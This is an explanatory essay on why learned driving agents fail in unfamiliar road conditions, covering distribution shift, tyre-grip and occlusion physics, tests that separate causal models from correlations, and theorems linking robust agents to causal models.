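# Why learned driving agents fail in unfamiliar road conditions, and whether causal models would help

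## Learned driving agents, changed conditions and causal models

A learned driving agent is software that controls a vehicle using a rule acquired in training, usually stored in a neural network, rather than one written by engineers. Such agents often drive well in the conditions their training covered and badly outside them. Suppose a car trained only on dry, sunny roads reaches its first snowy bend. Snow hides the lane markings and road edges, so the camera images look unlike anything in the training data. The tyres also have much less grip. Engineers measure grip by the friction coefficient, μ, the largest force a tyre can deliver divided by the load on it. It is roughly 0.8 on dry asphalt and far lower on ice, so the speed and steering that took the car round the same bend in summer may now send it off the road.

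The car may misread where the road goes, or it may read the road correctly and enter the bend too fast. Waymo (2017), the driverless-taxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, made the same distinction when it announced winter tests in Michigan, saying that winter affects both what a driver can see and how the vehicle handles.

A common explanation is that the agent lacks a causal model, roughly an account of what causes what. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018) makes a strong version of this claim in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, writing that robustness to changed conditions "requires a causal model of the environment". Whether that is true of driving depends a good deal on what "requires" and "model" mean, and on how these agents learn their rules.

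### How a driving agent learns

A driving agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes (camera images, its own speed, a route instruction, often laser or radar readings) into what it does, which may be a steering angle and a pedal position or a planned path for the next few seconds. Older systems split this job among separate programs for perception, prediction, planning and control. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the move to "end-to-end" systems, in which training adjusts everything between the sensors and the plan to suit the final driving task. This history begins with ALVINN, an early network that mapped road images to steering commands, and continues with PilotNet, which learned to steer on real roads from human demonstrations. Current systems have a great deal of internal structure.

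Most learned driving agents are trained by behaviour cloning. Developers record human drivers, then adjust a network until its output matches what the drivers did. If o is an observation, a the human's action and π the policy, training minimises the average of a loss L(π(o), a) over the recorded pairs. This loss does not depend on why the driver braked or what would have happened otherwise. An input that merely accompanies braking in the recordings can therefore lower the loss as much as the real reason for braking does. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) says behaviour cloning is still the dominant method, and argues that more recordings alone will not fix its weaknesses.

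Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward r at each step (negative for a crash, for example), and training raises the expected total E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Because the agent crashes often while learning, training happens mostly in simulation, and it often takes billions of simulated steps. Rowe and colleagues reduce the computation needed by training a small "teacher" policy this way in a simplified world where every car runs a copy of the same policy, and then training a larger camera-based policy to imitate the teacher.

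Unlike a cloned policy, an agent trained by reinforcement learning learns from the consequences of its own actions, but only as the simulator models them. If every simulated road has a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.8, the agent will not learn how to drive on ice through trial and error.

Deployed systems often mix methods. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes networks that the company trains partly by reinforcement in simulation, and a separate onboard layer that verifies each planned path. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that this layer checks plans against physical limits and traffic law, and that detailed maps act as a "prior", a stored expectation that current sensor readings supplement. By contrast, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people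 think*, the British company Wayve trains a single network for the whole task, and Tesla replaced its older code with an end-to-end design. Waymo's head of onboard software told reporters for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that relying on a single such system introduces risks, though Waymo has a commercial interest in saying so. The difference matters for the causal question because engineers can put physical knowledge directly into a mixed system.

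### Why a good test score can mislead

Developers normally set aside part of their recordings and test the policy on that part. This catches a network that has memorised its training examples, but it measures average error only on the same roads, seasons, sensors and drivers as in training. If the recordings contain no snow, two policies could get identical scores and still behave in completely different ways on snow.

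In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) trained driving policies on rural summer roads in dry daylight. They then tested the policies in a simulator built from real footage, changing the scene, season, weather, time of day or nearby road users. One policy had a success rate of 100% in the familiar setting, but averaged 63% with one condition changed and 49% with three changed.

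It also matters whether a test is open-loop or closed-loop. In an open-loop test, evaluators compare the policy's outputs with a recording, and the outputs don't affect what happens next. Waymo compares open-loop simulation to "stepping into a video replay", where the traffic moves but does not react. In a closed-loop test, the policy drives in a simulator or on a road, so each action affects what it observes next.

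*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested released driving models on a basic manoeuvre, turning at a junction. On NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark that scores short plans made from recorded moments, the four models that had scores planned 86 to 95% of turns successfully. Six models then drove in three photorealistic simulators under a more lenient pass rule. Their average success rate was 36%, and no model exceeded 68% in any simulator. Replays of the recorded human drives passed 88 to 100%.

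NAVSIM's test recordings were new to the models, so memorisation does not explain their results. But human drivers had reached every situation in those recordings. When a policy drives itself, its small errors carry it into positions that no human recording contains, where it may err more. Familiarity with the simulator also affected performance. Five of the seven policies in the comparison had a "home" simulator, one on which their developers had trained them or reported results. Those five passed 64% of turns on their home simulator and 36% on the other two, though neither the weather nor the tyres had changed.

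Open-loop scores are still somewhat informative. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) cites a finding by Waymo researchers that, within one family of network designs, open-loop error and closed-loop failure fall together predictably as data and computing power grow. The relation does not hold between designs. A developer improving one system can therefore learn something from open-loop error, but it is probably not much help to a buyer comparing two systems. Neither of them can use it to predict how a system will handle snow.

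### Kinds of change

Distribution shift is a difference between training conditions and conditions of use. Inputs inside the range that training covered are in-distribution, and inputs outside it are out-of-distribution. If x is what the agent observes and y is the right response, covariate shift is a change in P(x), the probabilities of different observations, while P(y | x), the right response given an observation, stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision system trained on daytime images and then used at night. A parked lorry looks darker at night, but the system should still recognise it as a parked lorry.

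Mechanism shift is a change in how causes produce effects, and it may change P(y | x). On a slippery road, for example, the same pressure on the brake pedal produces a longer slide, so the agent needs to brake earlier. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds of shift by whether the change is in something upstream of the inputs or in the process that generates y.

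Whether a change in road conditions counts as a mechanism shift depends on which variables are used to describe driving. If the description includes grip, ice only gives that variable an unusual value, and the physics linking grip to sliding stays the same. If the description omits grip because no sensor reports it, the car's response to braking seems to change for no reason. Grip is then a latent variable, one that affects the outcome but isn't directly observable. Much of the apparent mechanism shift that a driving agent encounters may be a latent variable taking values that it never took in training.

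Some situations have no counterpart in training. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows mathematically that the usual measure of change in P(y | x) is ill-defined where test inputs lie outside the range of the training inputs, because there is no old relation there to compare with the new one. For example, if a policy's training data never included a person directing traffic by hand, the policy has learned no response to one, rather than a wrong response, and its output is extrapolation.

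Snow belongs under the first two headings because it changes both appearance and grip. The change in appearance does not in itself call for a new response, but the change in grip does. Mallak and Maalouf's list of varied conditions includes winter and snow but not tyre grip, so a good score on their snowy roads is evidence only that an agent can handle the change in appearance.

Roadworks mainly change what signs and markings mean. In Germany, for instance, temporary yellow lines override the permanent white ones, so the correct response to a white line changes. Because the yellow lines and cones are visible, the complete image is new, but the rule for responding to complete images is the same as before. This helps only a policy that has learned the complete rule. A policy that has learned to "stay between the white lines" relies on a relation that no longer holds. Roadworks cause a similar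 problem for stored maps, and Waymo mentions sudden detours and temporary stop signs as examples of what its cars must work out on the spot.

Occlusion, the blocking of the line of sight, removes information. A parked van may hide a child or an empty pavement, and the camera image is the same either way. Droplets, grime and ice on sensors can also remove information (Waymo, 2022). No policy can tell from such an image what is hidden, so it can only act sensibly given what might be there. Occlusion is not always a shift from the training conditions, since parked vans are common in any city's recordings. It becomes one when blocked views grow more frequent, or when what tends to be behind the van changes, as it does outside a school at three o'clock.

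Sorting cases this way helps in choosing a remedy. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) points out that a change in P(y | x) can come from a changed mechanism, a shift in an unobserved common cause, or biased data selection. These causes need different remedies but can produce the same statistical pattern, so telling them apart requires some account of how the data arose.

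### What a causal model is

A causal model is a set of variables and mechanisms that predicts what happens under interventions as well as what usually goes together. An intervention is a change from outside that sets a variable to a value, written do(X = x), or alters the mechanism that produces it. A small model of the snowy bend, for a car braking at a fixed speed, could look like this:

weather → road surface → appearance

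road surface → grip → stopping distance

Each arrow stands for a mechanism. With W for weather, S for surface, A for appearance, G for grip and D for stopping distance, the model splits the joint probability into one factor per variable:

P(W, S, A, G, D) = P(W) · P(S | W) · P(A | S) · P(G | S) · P(D | G)

The first of three events to compare is the car observing a white road. In this invented example, snow covers 10% of roads, and 95% of snowy roads look white, as do 5% of dry ones because of pale concrete or dried salt. Bayes' rule then gives a probability of 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.045), or about 68%, that a white road is snowy. Observing white is therefore good evidence of poor grip, although the colour itself does not affect grip.

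In the second case, somebody paints a road white, which is the intervention do(A = white). The chance of snow stays at 10%, because the paint, rather than the surface condition, now determines the road's appearance.

The third is that a test-track crew floods a stretch of road and freezes it, which is do(S = ice). The factor P(S | W) drops out, since the weather no longer decides the surface, and the rest stay as they were:

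P(W, A, G, D | do(S = ice)) = P(W) · P(A | ice) · P(G | ice) · P(D | G)

If someone deliberately ices a road, grip falls and the stopping distance grows. The road may not look white, since thin ice is often dark. The ice also tells us nothing about the weather, whereas ice on an ordinary road would suggest a cold night. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain this kind of intervention with a lawn sprinkler. Once someone turns it on by hand, the season no longer determines whether it runs, so the arrow from season to sprinkler is removed from the causal graph.

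The car from the opening learned to drive without snow. Every white road in its training data was concrete or salt, and gripped well. Its association between white and safe was accurate there, but it fails on the bend because the surface has changed in a way it never did in training.

A graph can fit the data and still have its causal arrows pointing the wrong way. Kaddour and colleagues show that reversing the arrows in the sprinkler example, so that slippery pavement comes before rain, can imply the same statistical pattern. Observational data alone would not reveal the mistake, but an intervention would. If the reversed graph were right, making the pavement slippery would change the chance of rain, and an experiment would show that it doesn't.

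*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) treats many distribution shifts as interventions on a causal model. One example is masking some of an agent's inputs, which is similar to occlusion. The paper also lists shifts that do not fit this approach naturally, such as a change in the set of variables. Some driving situations with no counterpart in training appear to involve such a change.

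### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts questions about cause into three levels. Association concerns what one observation indicates about another, such as how likely poor grip is when the road is white. Intervention concerns the effect of acting. Counterfactuals concern what would have happened if something had been different, given what did happen. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives a driving example of an intervention question, "What if I brake hard, will my vehicle avoid an accident?", and of a counterfactual question asked afterwards, "Was it the hard brake that prevented the accident?"

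Answers at a lower level do not in general settle questions at a higher one. Suppose an analyst pools recordings of cars braking without noting the road surface. Human drivers slow down on snow, so the slower cars are more often on slippery roads and may well take longer to stop than the faster ones. If the analyst treated this correlation as causal, they would wrongly conclude that speeding up shortens the stop. Bareinboim and colleagues give a medical example in which physicians give the better of two treatments only to the oldest patients, and the recorded recovery rates are higher for the worse treatment.

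Pearl holds that no amount of passive observation closes this gap by itself. Driving agents have some access to two ways to close it. If the recordings include the surface, and surface is the only common cause of speed and stopping distance, the analyst can compare speeds within each surface and average the results: P(D | do(speed)) = Σₛ P(D | speed, s) · P(s). This requires recordings of each speed on each surface, and a causal assumption that cannot be derived from the recordings. The other way is to act and observe the results. Reinforcement learning does this, so its data are interventional, though only about the world in which the agent practised.

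### Three senses of "having" a causal model

Claims that a driving agent has, or needs, a causal model tend to run together three things that call for different evidence.

Engineers may have built a causal model into a driving agent. Bareinboim and colleagues propose agents that reason with an explicit causal diagram of their environment. A hand-written rule that lowers the speed limit when estimated grip falls is a modest version of the same idea. One can check whether engineers built in such a model by reading the agent's design.

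Or the agent may have learned a causal model in its weights without anyone putting it there. Richens and Everitt point to a network that other researchers trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Those researchers found a representation of the board inside the network, and when they altered it, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. Altering the representation matters more than finding it, because a network might encode road grip without using it to brake. Only altering the encoding would show whether the driving depends on it.

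The weakest claim is that the agent acts as if it had a causal model. It slows for ice, wet leaves and spilled diesel, but not for white paint. Richens and Everitt prove a result of this general kind. If an agent does well under a large enough range of changes, an outsider could reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from its choices. They call the policy "informationally equivalent" to such a model. They also say that the agent must have learned one, which is fair if learning means that its behaviour carries the information. The result does not show that any part of the network stores a variable for grip or uses it to choose a speed.

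Public descriptions of real systems seldom make clear which sense applies. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) reports that the company's software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road surface, and adjusts speed, acceleration and braking when it detects lower traction. A hand-written rule could do that, as could a learned internal estimate of grip or a network that has associated certain textures with slow driving. All three would slow down on the snowy bend, but they would probably respond differently to black ice, which reduces grip without showing those textures.

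## What a causal model of traction or occlusion would contain

Testing whether a driving agent has a causal model of grip is hard until somebody writes down what the model would contain. For most driving decisions it can be quite small, with a few variables, some school physics for the tyres, and some geometry for the parts of the road the car cannot see.

### How grip limits a car

A braked tyre turns slightly more slowly than the car's speed would imply, and engineers call the mismatch slip. For a wheel of radius r turning at angular speed ω on a car moving at speed v, *Determining Tyre Adhesion Characteristics Based on the Road Tests of Automobiles* defines braking slip as

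S = (v − rω) / v

A freely rolling wheel has zero slip, and a locked wheel, which slides without turning, has 100%. As the driver brakes harder, slip and braking force rise together until the force peaks. On the surfaces compared in *A Predictive Energy Management Strategy for Multi-Energy Source Vehicles*, the peak occurs at about 20% slip. Beyond the peak, more slip usually means less force.

The peak force is μ times the load on the tyre. On a level road the four tyres together carry the car's weight, mg, so the hardest possible deceleration is μmg/m, or μg. The mass cancels. A car that brakes steadily at this rate from speed v stops in a distance of

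v² / (2μg)

From 15 m/s (54 km/h), the formula gives a braking distance of about 14 m at μ = 0.8 and 57 m at μ = 0.2, a plausible coefficient for packed snow. The official British braking distances, which the motoring organisation RAC reproduces, run from 6 m at 20 mph to 75 m at 70 mph. With μ = 0.67, the formula matches all six entries to within a metre. Whoever drew up the table probably used much the same formula, so the match is not evidence about real cars. The Highway Code's *Driving in adverse weather conditions (226 to 237)*, part of Britain's official guide for road users, warns that stopping distances on ice or snow can be ten times greater than on dry roads, which would put μ near 0.07.

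Cornering also depends on tyre force. A car in a bend of radius R needs a sideways acceleration of v²/R, so its top speed there is √(μgR). For R = 50 m, this is 19.8 m/s at μ = 0.8 and 9.9 m/s at μ = 0.2. Cutting grip to a quarter therefore halves the top cornering speed, although it quadruples the stopping distance.

Braking and steering share one limit, which engineers draw as a "friction circle". Oeltjen, Sobolewski and colleagues (2025), in *Online Slip Detection and Friction Coefficient Estimation for Autonomous Racing*, use it to relate μ to a car's forward and sideways accelerations:

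√(aₓ² + aᵧ²) ≤ μg

Suppose the car takes the 50 m bend at 9 m/s with μ = 0.2. Turning uses 1.62 m/s² of the available 1.96 m/s². Turning and braking combine as the perpendicular sides of a right-angled triangle, so the driver can still add about 1.1 m/s² of braking, a little over half of what a straight road would allow. Drivers should therefore brake before an icy bend, as the Highway Code advises.

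The traction model adds detail to the earlier graph's path from road surface to stopping distance:

surface, tyres, temperature → μ → largest tyre force → stopping distance, cornering speed

The road surface is only one cause of μ. *A review on estimation of vehicle tyre-road friction* (Huang and Fan, 2024) adds tyre material, tyre pressure and air temperature. Fitting winter tyres raises μ on snow without changing the front camera's image, and an agent with this model would need to drive differently afterwards.

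### Inferring grip before the car slides

Grip is a latent variable, so an agent has to infer it from its causes or effects. Oeltjen and colleagues note that cameras, laser scanners and microphones can identify the type of surface but usually allow only a coarse estimate of friction. Estimates from the car's own motion tend to be more accurate, but they describe the road under the wheels, not the road ahead.

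A car's acceleration gives a lower bound on the friction coefficient, μ. If a car on a level road brakes at 4 m/s² without sliding, μ must be at least 4/9.81, or about 0.41, but it could be 0.9. A driver who never brakes harder than 2 m/s² will learn only that μ is at least about 0.2. Once the tyres begin to slide, the deceleration gives an estimate of μ, but by then the car has already reached the limit of its grip.

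Wheel slip might provide more information about friction during gentle braking. If the same light braking force produced more slip on a slippery surface than on a good one, the slope of the force-slip curve near zero would indicate the curve's peak. Engineers have argued for decades about whether it does. Ojala (2026), in *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories*, observes that estimates of the slope are noisy and that the slope does not always track friction from one surface to another. *Road Friction Virtual Sensing*, a review by Acosta, Kanarachos and Blundell, describes field trials covering 40 combinations of hard pavement, tyre type, wear and wetness. Maximum friction varied almost threefold between the pavements, but the slope did not distinguish them. It did vary with the tyre, and was steeper for worn tyres than for new ones. The slope method may work better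 where loose material such as snow or gravel lies between the tyre and the road. Other methods fit the curve at higher tyre forces, where surfaces do differ, but one of those in the review needed the car to be using 60 to 70% of the available friction.

An agent that is unsure about grip can test it with a small intervention, in the causal sense. The Highway Code tells drivers on snow or ice to choose a safe place and brake gently. Braking at 1.5 m/s² makes the tyres slide if μ is 0.1 but not if it is 0.2 or 0.8, so the test can reveal ice but cannot distinguish packed snow from dry asphalt. Acosta and colleagues also describe an automated version in which the car drives its front wheels while braking its rear ones, which puts large forces on the tyres but barely changes the car's speed.

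### What an unseen region may contain

A causal model of occlusion has to represent which areas the car cannot see, what has entered them, and what might be in them that the car has never observed.

Geometry determines which region is occluded. *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) defines the occluded region as every part of the map that is outside the sensors' view and not occupied by a detected object. For a parked van, straight lines from the sensor past the van's edges bound the region behind it. If either the van or the car moves, the model can predict how the region will change.

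Objects also continue to exist when hidden, as when a child walks behind the van. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) combines this persistence with geometry in one update rule. At each step, the rule computes every position that each seen or possible hidden road user could reach, then separates the positions inside the car's field of view from those outside it. This allows for someone disappearing behind an obstacle and coming out again. The rule also uses observations of empty space. If the car's sensors showed 10 m of empty pavement a second ago, and pedestrians move at no more than 3 m/s, then nobody can be more than 3 m into that stretch now, even if a van has since blocked the view.

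The possibility that a road user is hidden from the car is the hardest part of the model to learn from recordings. Wang and colleagues argue that a policy cannot learn to map hazards directly to safe actions when the hazards are invisible. That seems slightly too strong, because a van that hides a child is visible, and human drivers slow down beside vans, so a cloned policy could learn to do the same. But the policy would have learned a response to vans, and it might not slow down beside a hedge, which can hide a child just as well.

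Engineers often handle occlusion by assuming that the hidden area contains another road user. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) places "phantom" vehicles in hidden areas and derives speed limits from them, on the grounds that expert drivers usually respond to a blocked view by changing their speed rather than their path.

Nyberg and colleagues compared three versions of a planner in a simulated approach to a blind crest. The car started at 14 m/s with a target of 15 m/s, and its view shrank from 50 m to 15 m as it neared the top. A version that considered only visible vehicles maintained its speed and could not stop for a stationary car beyond the crest. Adding a safety filter that allowed for hidden vehicles prevented the collision, but it triggered emergency braking whether or not anything was there. The full version accounted for the hidden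 region when planning, so it slowed down early and did not need the filter to intervene. The simulation assumed perfect perception of everything in view and fixed maximum braking at 5 m/s², equivalent to a friction coefficient (μ) of about 0.5, so grip did not vary.

### Combining grip and visibility

The Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* includes the instruction to drive at a speed that allows stopping well within the distance one can see to be clear. If d is that distance and t is the reaction time, the car covers v·t before the brakes act and v²/(2μg) afterwards, so

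v·t + v² / (2μg) ≤ d

Solving the quadratic for v gives the highest safe speed:

v = √((μgt)² + 2μgd) − μgt

With 20 m of clear road and a reaction time of 0.5 s, the safe speed is 14.2 m/s at μ = 0.8 and 7.9 m/s at μ = 0.2. The road-safety charity Brake reports an average human reaction time of 1.5 s, from a review of the academic literature. At that reaction time, the safe speeds fall to 9.5 and 6.4 m/s.

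A model of occlusion that leaves out grip can allow a speed that is too high for a slippery road. With the figures from Nyberg and colleagues' simulation (15 m of view, a 0.2 s delay and braking at 5 m/s²), the same rule gives 11.3 m/s as the highest speed from which a car can stop for a stationary obstacle. On a road with μ = 0.2, stopping from that speed takes about 35 m.

Now suppose a policy has learned from recordings of careful drivers on good and poor surfaces, with long and short views, but that no recording combined a poor surface with a short view. The rule gives these speeds, again for a reaction time of 0.5 s:

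| | 40 m of clear view | 20 m of clear view |
|---|---|---|
| μ = 0.8 | 21.4 m/s | 14.2 m/s |
| μ = 0.2 | 11.6 m/s | 7.9 m/s (not in training) |

Several simple patterns fit the three speeds the policy has seen. It might apply the lower of two learned speed limits, one for short views and one for slippery roads. That gives 11.6 m/s in the new case, and the car would hit an obstacle 20 m away at about 32 km/h. It might subtract both reductions, which gives an overcautious 4.4 m/s. Or it might multiply them, which gives 7.7 m/s, close to the right answer. The training data alone do not favour any of these patterns, so an agent without a causal model could get the new case right, but partly by luck.

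The stopping rule works in the new case because a van does not affect the tyres' grip and ice does not affect the lines of sight. Each mechanism supplies one number, and the equation combines the two in the same way even if that pair has never occurred before. The equation still holds when the numbers are correlated, as in a snowstorm, which may shorten the view and reduce grip at once.

Some mechanisms interact, though. A crest hides the road beyond it and also takes weight off the tyres as the car goes over. At 12 m/s on a crest with a vertical radius of 100 m, the load drops by about 15%, which reduces the available braking force. A model that treated grip and visibility separately would somewhat overestimate that force. The rule also depends on choosing the right value for d. It assumes a stationary obstacle at the edge of the clear stretch, so if a child could step out from behind a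 van 5 m ahead, d is 5 m.

### Tests that separate a causal model from a correlation

Slippery roads are often white, so an agent may drive well in winter by slowing down for white surfaces without estimating grip. Testers can check for this by varying appearance and grip independently. A dry road dusted with salt looks white but has good grip. According to Oxfordshire County Council, black ice can look like a glossy sheen and is sometimes not visible at all. An agent that relies on whiteness will slow down on the salted road but not on the black ice.

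This pair of tests is easy to misread. Whiteness is real evidence of snow, so an agent with an excellent causal model should also slow down when it first sees white. And no agent can respond to ice of which it has no evidence. The test therefore needs another stage, in which the agent brakes and gets evidence about grip itself. Once it knows the grip, colour should make no difference to the stopping distance it expects. In the earlier notation,

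P(D | G, A) = P(D | G)

If the agent brakes firmly on the salted road and the tires grip, it should pick up speed again. It should slow down for the next bend if its wheels have slipped on a dark road, even if the surface looks ordinary.

The agent should also slow down by the right amount. In a bend, a quarter of the grip means it should drive at half the speed. An agent that always slows by 20% on slippery roads has probably learned a category rather than how speed should depend on grip. Testers could also lower μ in ways unrelated to winter, such as the spilt diesel and rain after a dry spell that the Highway Code mentions. If a simulator gives both the same μ as packed snow, an agent that has sensed the grip should choose similar speeds on all three surfaces.

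For occlusion, testers can build two runs that end with the same image of a parked van on an empty street. In one run, a child walked behind the van three seconds earlier. An agent that represents hidden people should be more cautious in that run. A policy whose only input is the current frame cannot tell the runs apart, so it cannot pass the test however much it is trained. To check whether an agent takes geometry into account, testers could compare how it drives past a van parked flush against a wall, where nobody could fit behind it, and past a hedge that hides a driveway.

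Roadworks allow a similar comparison. Cones close a lane when they are placed across it, but not when they are stacked on the verge. An agent that has learned to change lanes whenever it sees cones will do so in both cases, and it may drive into a lane that workers have closed with barriers alone. In the Highway Code, green/yellow road studs mark temporary lane layouts, so a British test could change the layout without any cones.

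An agent's performance is harder to grade around traffic cones than on ice. The agent needs to know whether the lane is open, which no sensor measures, and cones are evidence of that only by convention. If the wind has blown a cone into an open lane, the cone is an obstacle, but the lane is not closed. If that cone is standing upright, reasonable drivers might disagree about what to do.

Passing all these tests would support the weakest claim in the previous section, that the agent acts as if it had a causal model, but only if developers had kept the test cases out of training. Otherwise, a large network that had seen enough salted roads could have memorised them as exceptions.

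### What the model does not supply

Even when the model's structure is correct, the stopping rule depends on a value for μ that perception has to provide. The best of the standard real-time estimators that Ojala simulated was still wrong by about 0.1 on average. An error of that size hardly matters on a dry road, where an agent that estimates μ as 0.9 when it is 0.8 will choose a speed at which it stops about 1.6 m beyond a 20 m clear view. If it estimates μ as 0.3 when it is 0.2, it will overshoot by nearly 8 m.

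Other parameters can also be wrong. Peak friction is the right value of μ only if the brakes hold the tyres near the peak, as anti-lock systems are designed to do. If the wheels lock, the stopping distance is longer than the formula predicts.

The model may also lack a variable that matters. The formulas above assume a level road. On a 5% downhill slope, gravity cancels part of the braking, and the stopping distance from 15 m/s grows from 14 to 15 m at μ = 0.8 and from 57 to 76 m at μ = 0.2. A developer who tested the model only on dry roads could easily conclude that slope was not worth including.

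A crash on a snowy bend is weak evidence that an agent lacks a causal model, because the agent may have had one and misjudged the surface.

### How much detail a decision needs

The slope example suggests a rough criterion for including a detail in the model: whether leaving it out would change the decision by more than the safety margin allows. By this standard, a single value of μ is enough to choose a speed well before a bend, but not to control a car that is already sliding. *Learning dynamics models for velocity estimation in autonomous racing* (Wegrzynowski, Czechmanowski and colleagues, 2024) uses a network to predict tyre forces, which are scaled by μ, rather than a model that treats the car as a point or ignores those forces. *Semilinear single-track vehicle models with distributed tyre friction dynamics* (Romano, Aamo and colleagues, 2026) goes into much more detail, describing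 how tiny bristle-like elements of the tyre bend at each point where it touches the road. This model captures slight low-speed oscillations that simpler tyre models miss, but a driverless taxi doesn't need that detail to decide how fast to approach a snowy bend.

A model can also be too coarse. Suppose an agent sorts roads into "normal" and "slippery", and "slippery" covers μ = 0.1 to μ = 0.4. The stopping distance from 15 m/s on a slippery road then ranges from 29 to 115 m, so the model cannot predict how far the agent will travel after braking. The agent could still be safe by always planning for 115 m, but it would be very slow on wet leaves. Splitting the category in two might fix this without requiring a precise value of μ.

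To pass a parked van that may be hiding a road user, the agent often needs only a limit on how fast anyone could emerge. Blind junctions are harder. Wang and colleagues point out that a car that is allowed no risk may be unable to move until it has seen the whole hidden area, which it often cannot do without moving. They instead let the designer set a small tolerable probability of harm. The agent then needs to estimate how likely it is that someone is there, which it cannot do from the geometry of the junction.

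## Theorems on whether robust agents must hold a causal model

Richens and Everitt proved that a causal model can be reconstructed from a robust agent's choices. It is therefore hard to argue that a large collection of learned habits could pass every test of grip and occlusion described so far without a causal model, because the habits together would carry the same information as the model. How far this applies to driving depends on the theorem's conditions, some of which fit driving badly.

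### The decision problem

The theorem concerns an agent making a single decision. The agent observes some of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a utility, a number that depends on the action and the state of the world. A causal graph links the variables that make up this state, and the agent may observe only a few of them. Richens and Everitt assume nothing about how the agent learned or its internal structure, so the result applies to both neural networks and hand-written programs.

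The theorems restrict the task in two ways. First, the action may affect the utility directly, but not by changing the world first. Labelling a photograph qualifies, since the label does not alter the picture. Second, the best action must depend on the state of the world. If one speed were best on every road, an agent could always drive at that speed without knowing anything about roads.

The agent has to cope with local interventions, which replace the value v of a variable with f(v), where f may not depend on any other variable. For example, an experimenter could set the surface to ice, lower every air temperature by ten degrees, or swap wet roads for dry ones. Icing the road whenever traffic is heavy is not local, because it makes the road surface depend on traffic. If ice already affects traffic, that rule would create a causal loop, so checking whether the rule makes sense requires knowing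 part of the causal graph. Richens and Everitt also allow mixtures, in which the intervention is chosen at random, and they let the experimenter hide some of the agent's inputs.

Regret is the utility an agent gives up compared with the best policy for the changed conditions. The agent meets a regret bound δ if, for every shift σ in the set,

E[U | best policy for σ] − E[U | agent's policy for σ] ≤ δ

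The agent knows which shift has occurred, but it gets no practice under it.

### Necessary and sufficient

Theorem 1 covers a perfect agent, one with zero regret under every mixture of local interventions. Its policies determine the causal graph of all the variables that affect the utility, and all the probabilities in that graph. Variables that don't affect the utility, such as the song on the car radio, stay unknown.

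The theorem holds for "almost all" tasks, meaning that a task with randomly drawn probabilities and utilities has zero probability of being an exception. One exception is a task where a variable widens the spread of possible utilities without changing the average. That variable never changes the best action, so the policy contains no information about it.

Theorem 2 covers imperfect agents. If an agent's regret is at most δ, an outsider can recover an approximate causal model, and for small δ the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to δ. The recovered graph may miss weak causal links because of these errors, but it never includes false ones.

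Theorem 3 is the converse. Anyone who has the causal model, including all common causes of its variables, can work out the best policy for any shift and any utility that depends on those variables. If the model's probabilities are slightly wrong, the regret is also small, and again roughly proportional to the error. So under these conditions an approximate causal model is both necessary and sufficient for low regret, where "sufficient" means that an agent that knows the shift can derive the right action from the model.

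### Reading a probability off a choice

The proof works by finding the point at which an agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent approaching a bend can slow down or keep its speed. Slowing down carries a penalty of 1. Keeping speed carries a penalty of 10 if the bend is slippery and none otherwise. An experimenter makes the surface icy with probability q and otherwise makes it dry, in which case it is never slippery. The agent is given q but cannot see the road. The experimenter knows the penalties and wants to find p, the probability that ice makes this bend slippery.

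Keeping speed has an expected cost of 10 · q · p, so a perfect agent slows once this exceeds 1. The experimenter raises q from zero and sees the agent start to slow at q = 0.25. At that point the two options must cost the same:

10 × 0.25 × p = 1, so p = 0.4

The experimenter can infer that ice makes the bend slippery with probability 0.4 just by observing whether the agent slows down. In practice, the experimenter can try many random values of q and count how often the agent slows, which would be about 75% of trials in this example.

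The same method works further up the graph. Suppose the experimenter forces a frosty night with probability q and lets the weather determine the surface, and again makes the road dry and never slippery the rest of the time. If the agent starts to slow at q = 0.5, the probability of a slippery bend after frost is 1/(10 × 0.5), or 0.2. Ice makes the bend slippery with probability 0.4, so if frost never makes it slippery without ice, frost must produce ice with probability 0.2/0.4, or 0.5.

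The method also works for variables that matter only because the agent observes them, such as the road's colour. Suppose the agent sees a white road. With probability q, the experimenter forces ice and lets the ice determine the colour; otherwise, the experimenter makes the road dry and grippy and paints it white. Suppose the agent starts to slow at q = 0.4. Slowing is worthwhile once the chance of ice, given a white road, reaches 25%, since 10 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 1. If a fraction w of icy roads look white, that chance at q = 0.4 is 0.4w/(0.4w + 0.6), which equals 25% when w is one half.

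The experimenter finds the arrows by fixing every variable but one, then changing one of the fixed variables and checking whether the free variable's probabilities change. Forcing the surface from ice to gravel would move the agent's switching point, so surface affects slipperiness. Repainting the road would not move the switching point if the surface were fixed and the agent's camera covered.

An imperfect agent's switching point gives only a range for p. If the agent at the bend may have a regret of up to 0.2, it can start to slow anywhere from q = 0.2 to q = 0.3. An experimenter who knows this regret limit and sees the agent switch at q = 0.25 can conclude only that p lies between 0.32 and 0.48.

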